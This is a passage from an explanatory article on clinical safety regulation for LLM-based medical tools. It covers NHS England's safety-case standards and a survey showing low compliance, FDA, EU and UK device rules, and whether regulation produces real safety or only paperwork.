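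Health bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, which the review explains is a weaker duty than having to comply. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* nonetheless tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Changes in the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply and let it cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

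### How many hospitals comply?

Nobody monitors compliance centrally. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues measured it by sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 said how many digital tools they used. The total was 14,747, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

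| Safety case on file | Share of tools in use |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because not every organisation answered every question. In the median organisation, 25.6 percent of tools had both documents, which is higher than the overall share and suggests that organisations with many tools did worse. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and the largest of them had 50 tools. Eight of the thirteen were integrated care boards, which plan local services and typically use very few tools.

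A tool with a missing document is not necessarily dangerous, and the survey had no information on how much harm each tool could do. Two of the four researchers also sell clinical safety services, so they benefit if hospitals worry about compliance. But the hospitals supplied the figures themselves, and actual compliance may be worse than they reported. Some hospital trusts counted only three tools while another counted 1,115, and one respondent thought the standards covered only its five core record systems.

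The replies also show why Fox's account should include customers. One organisation did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case when it bought software, because it thought suppliers should provide one by default. Another had no clinical safety process until 2022. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) similarly wrote in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations when using tools that listen to consultations and write the notes.

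A follow-up analysis, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026, also found a shortage of people. Hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, usually clinicians with other duties. With 107 tools in the average trust and 220 working days in a year, that leaves less than three days a year for each tool. A HAZOP of the chemotherapy agent could take up that time before anyone tested a safeguard. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

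### What the rules say about LLMs

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance exempts decision support that meets four criteria, including independent review by a clinician. The chemotherapy agent would not qualify. It advises patients, and the FDA treats software that advises patients as a device. It also handles fevers that can kill within days, and the FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review them.

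A program that only advises doctors faces lighter regulation, and the FDA has relaxed it further. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, in 2022 the FDA regarded software as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

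One of its examples is close to MYCIN. The software recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, but not the patient's other drugs. A program with only those inputs could recommend gentamicin for a patient on cisplatin. The example is an illustration rather than a design, but it shows that a program can have the gap that worried Fox's group and still fall outside the FDA's review.

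The independent-review criterion is also weaker than it looks. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it, as well as relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. A developer could provide all this for an LLM without being able to show what produced a particular recommendation.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper that considers a different approach to generative AI, which includes LLMs. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would grade a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. This improves on Fox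 and Thomson's four levels, which left out severity. On the FDA's proposed grid, an AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

The paper also proposes testing such devices somewhat as doctors are tested. Tests for agents would check, among other things, whether they notice a tool's errors and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Another proposal would let LLM developers send the FDA confidential information about a model, and companies that build on the model could cite that information. This might give a clinic's supplier some of the evidence it can't produce itself, but participation would be voluntary.

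The European Union is stricter about advice. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale, and its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An antibiotic adviser that escapes FDA oversight would normally need this assessment. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which leaves them less room to consider cost than the British formula does. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, but those for medical devices do not apply yet.

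In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a national commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and that 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the present rules were sufficient. In September 2026 the commission recommended staged authorisations for new AI models, which *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. It also suggested stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These recommendations advise the government and have no legal force.

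| Rules | LLM that advises a clinician | Agent that advises patients | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Exempt, or not enforced, if it meets the FDA's criteria | Medical device | Recommended for infusion pumps only |
| EU device rules | Medical device | Medical device | Not by that name, but manufacturers must document how they manage risk |
| UK device rules | Medical device if its purpose is medical | Medical device if its purpose is medical | Not by that name |
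| NHS standards in England | Covered | Covered | Expected from both the manufacturer and the hospital |

England therefore comes closest to requiring what Fox and Thomson proposed. But NHS England admits that its standards do not adequately address the risks of AI.

### Does regulation produce safety or paperwork?

When Oskrochi and colleagues did their survey, the English standards had existed for some 15 years, yet most tools had no safety case. This is weak evidence against Fox's view that regulation is what makes suppliers take safety seriously, because Fox's model was the drug industry, where a company can't sell its product until a regulator has approved it. An English hospital can start using a tool without a safety case, and probably nobody outside will notice. Even without such checks, the standards may have had some effect, but there is no survey from before 2009 to compare the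 figures with.

American device clearance is closer to Fox's model, and one recent product looks much like his group's designs. UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared software device with LLMs that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes instructions based on a plan that the patient's clinician specifies. Fixed algorithms, not the LLM, work out the dose, and safety locks prevent an inappropriate increase if the patient reports new symptoms, as Innolitics reports.

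The company might have chosen this design anyway, since few people would want an LLM to improvise insulin doses, but needing clearance gave it a strong reason to build something engineers could verify. The case is some evidence that regulation encourages rule-based safeguards. It can't show that patients come to less harm, because the clearance was based on checks of the software, its security and its usability, without any clinical testing.

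Regulation can also push developers towards products that escape it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, contrasted companies that have accepted FDA regulation with the many that are waiting for the agency to clarify its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Fox and Thomson had also warned that an overly strict policy would discourage valuable systems, though they thought a lax one could harm patients.

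The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents and did not judge their quality. They mention safety cases that were barely adapted from templates, copied between hospitals, or not updated after the system changed. The share of tools with a serious safety case is therefore probably below 17 percent. If NHS England penalised only missing documents, hospitals could reach full compliance by copying more safety cases.

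There is also little evidence that even good safety cases reduce harm. The FDA began recommending them for infusion pumps in 2010, after many incidents, but nobody seems to have measured whether incidents then became rarer. After building a cancer risk tool that complied with EU rules, McInerney, Scott and Johnson wrote in *Are Regulations Safe?* that it was unclear whether existing and planned rules sufficiently addressed patients' safety.

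The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. Monitoring can reveal failures that no earlier test would have found, but patients may already have been harmed by then, and the arrangement works only if somebody makes sure the monitoring happens. England's experience is a reason to decide who will do that before relaxing premarket checks.

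Fox and Thomson wanted a safety culture in which even marketing staff understood that their decisions could harm a patient. They suggested having employees sign a statement of safety policy with their contracts, but a signature is as easy to collect as a template. Inspectors would learn more by picking a few hazards from the clinic's log and watching staff run the tests for them. For example, staff could tell the agent to order gentamicin for an invented patient who had cisplatin two days ago. If the order reaches the pharmacy's test system, the safety case is wrong, even if it is well written.
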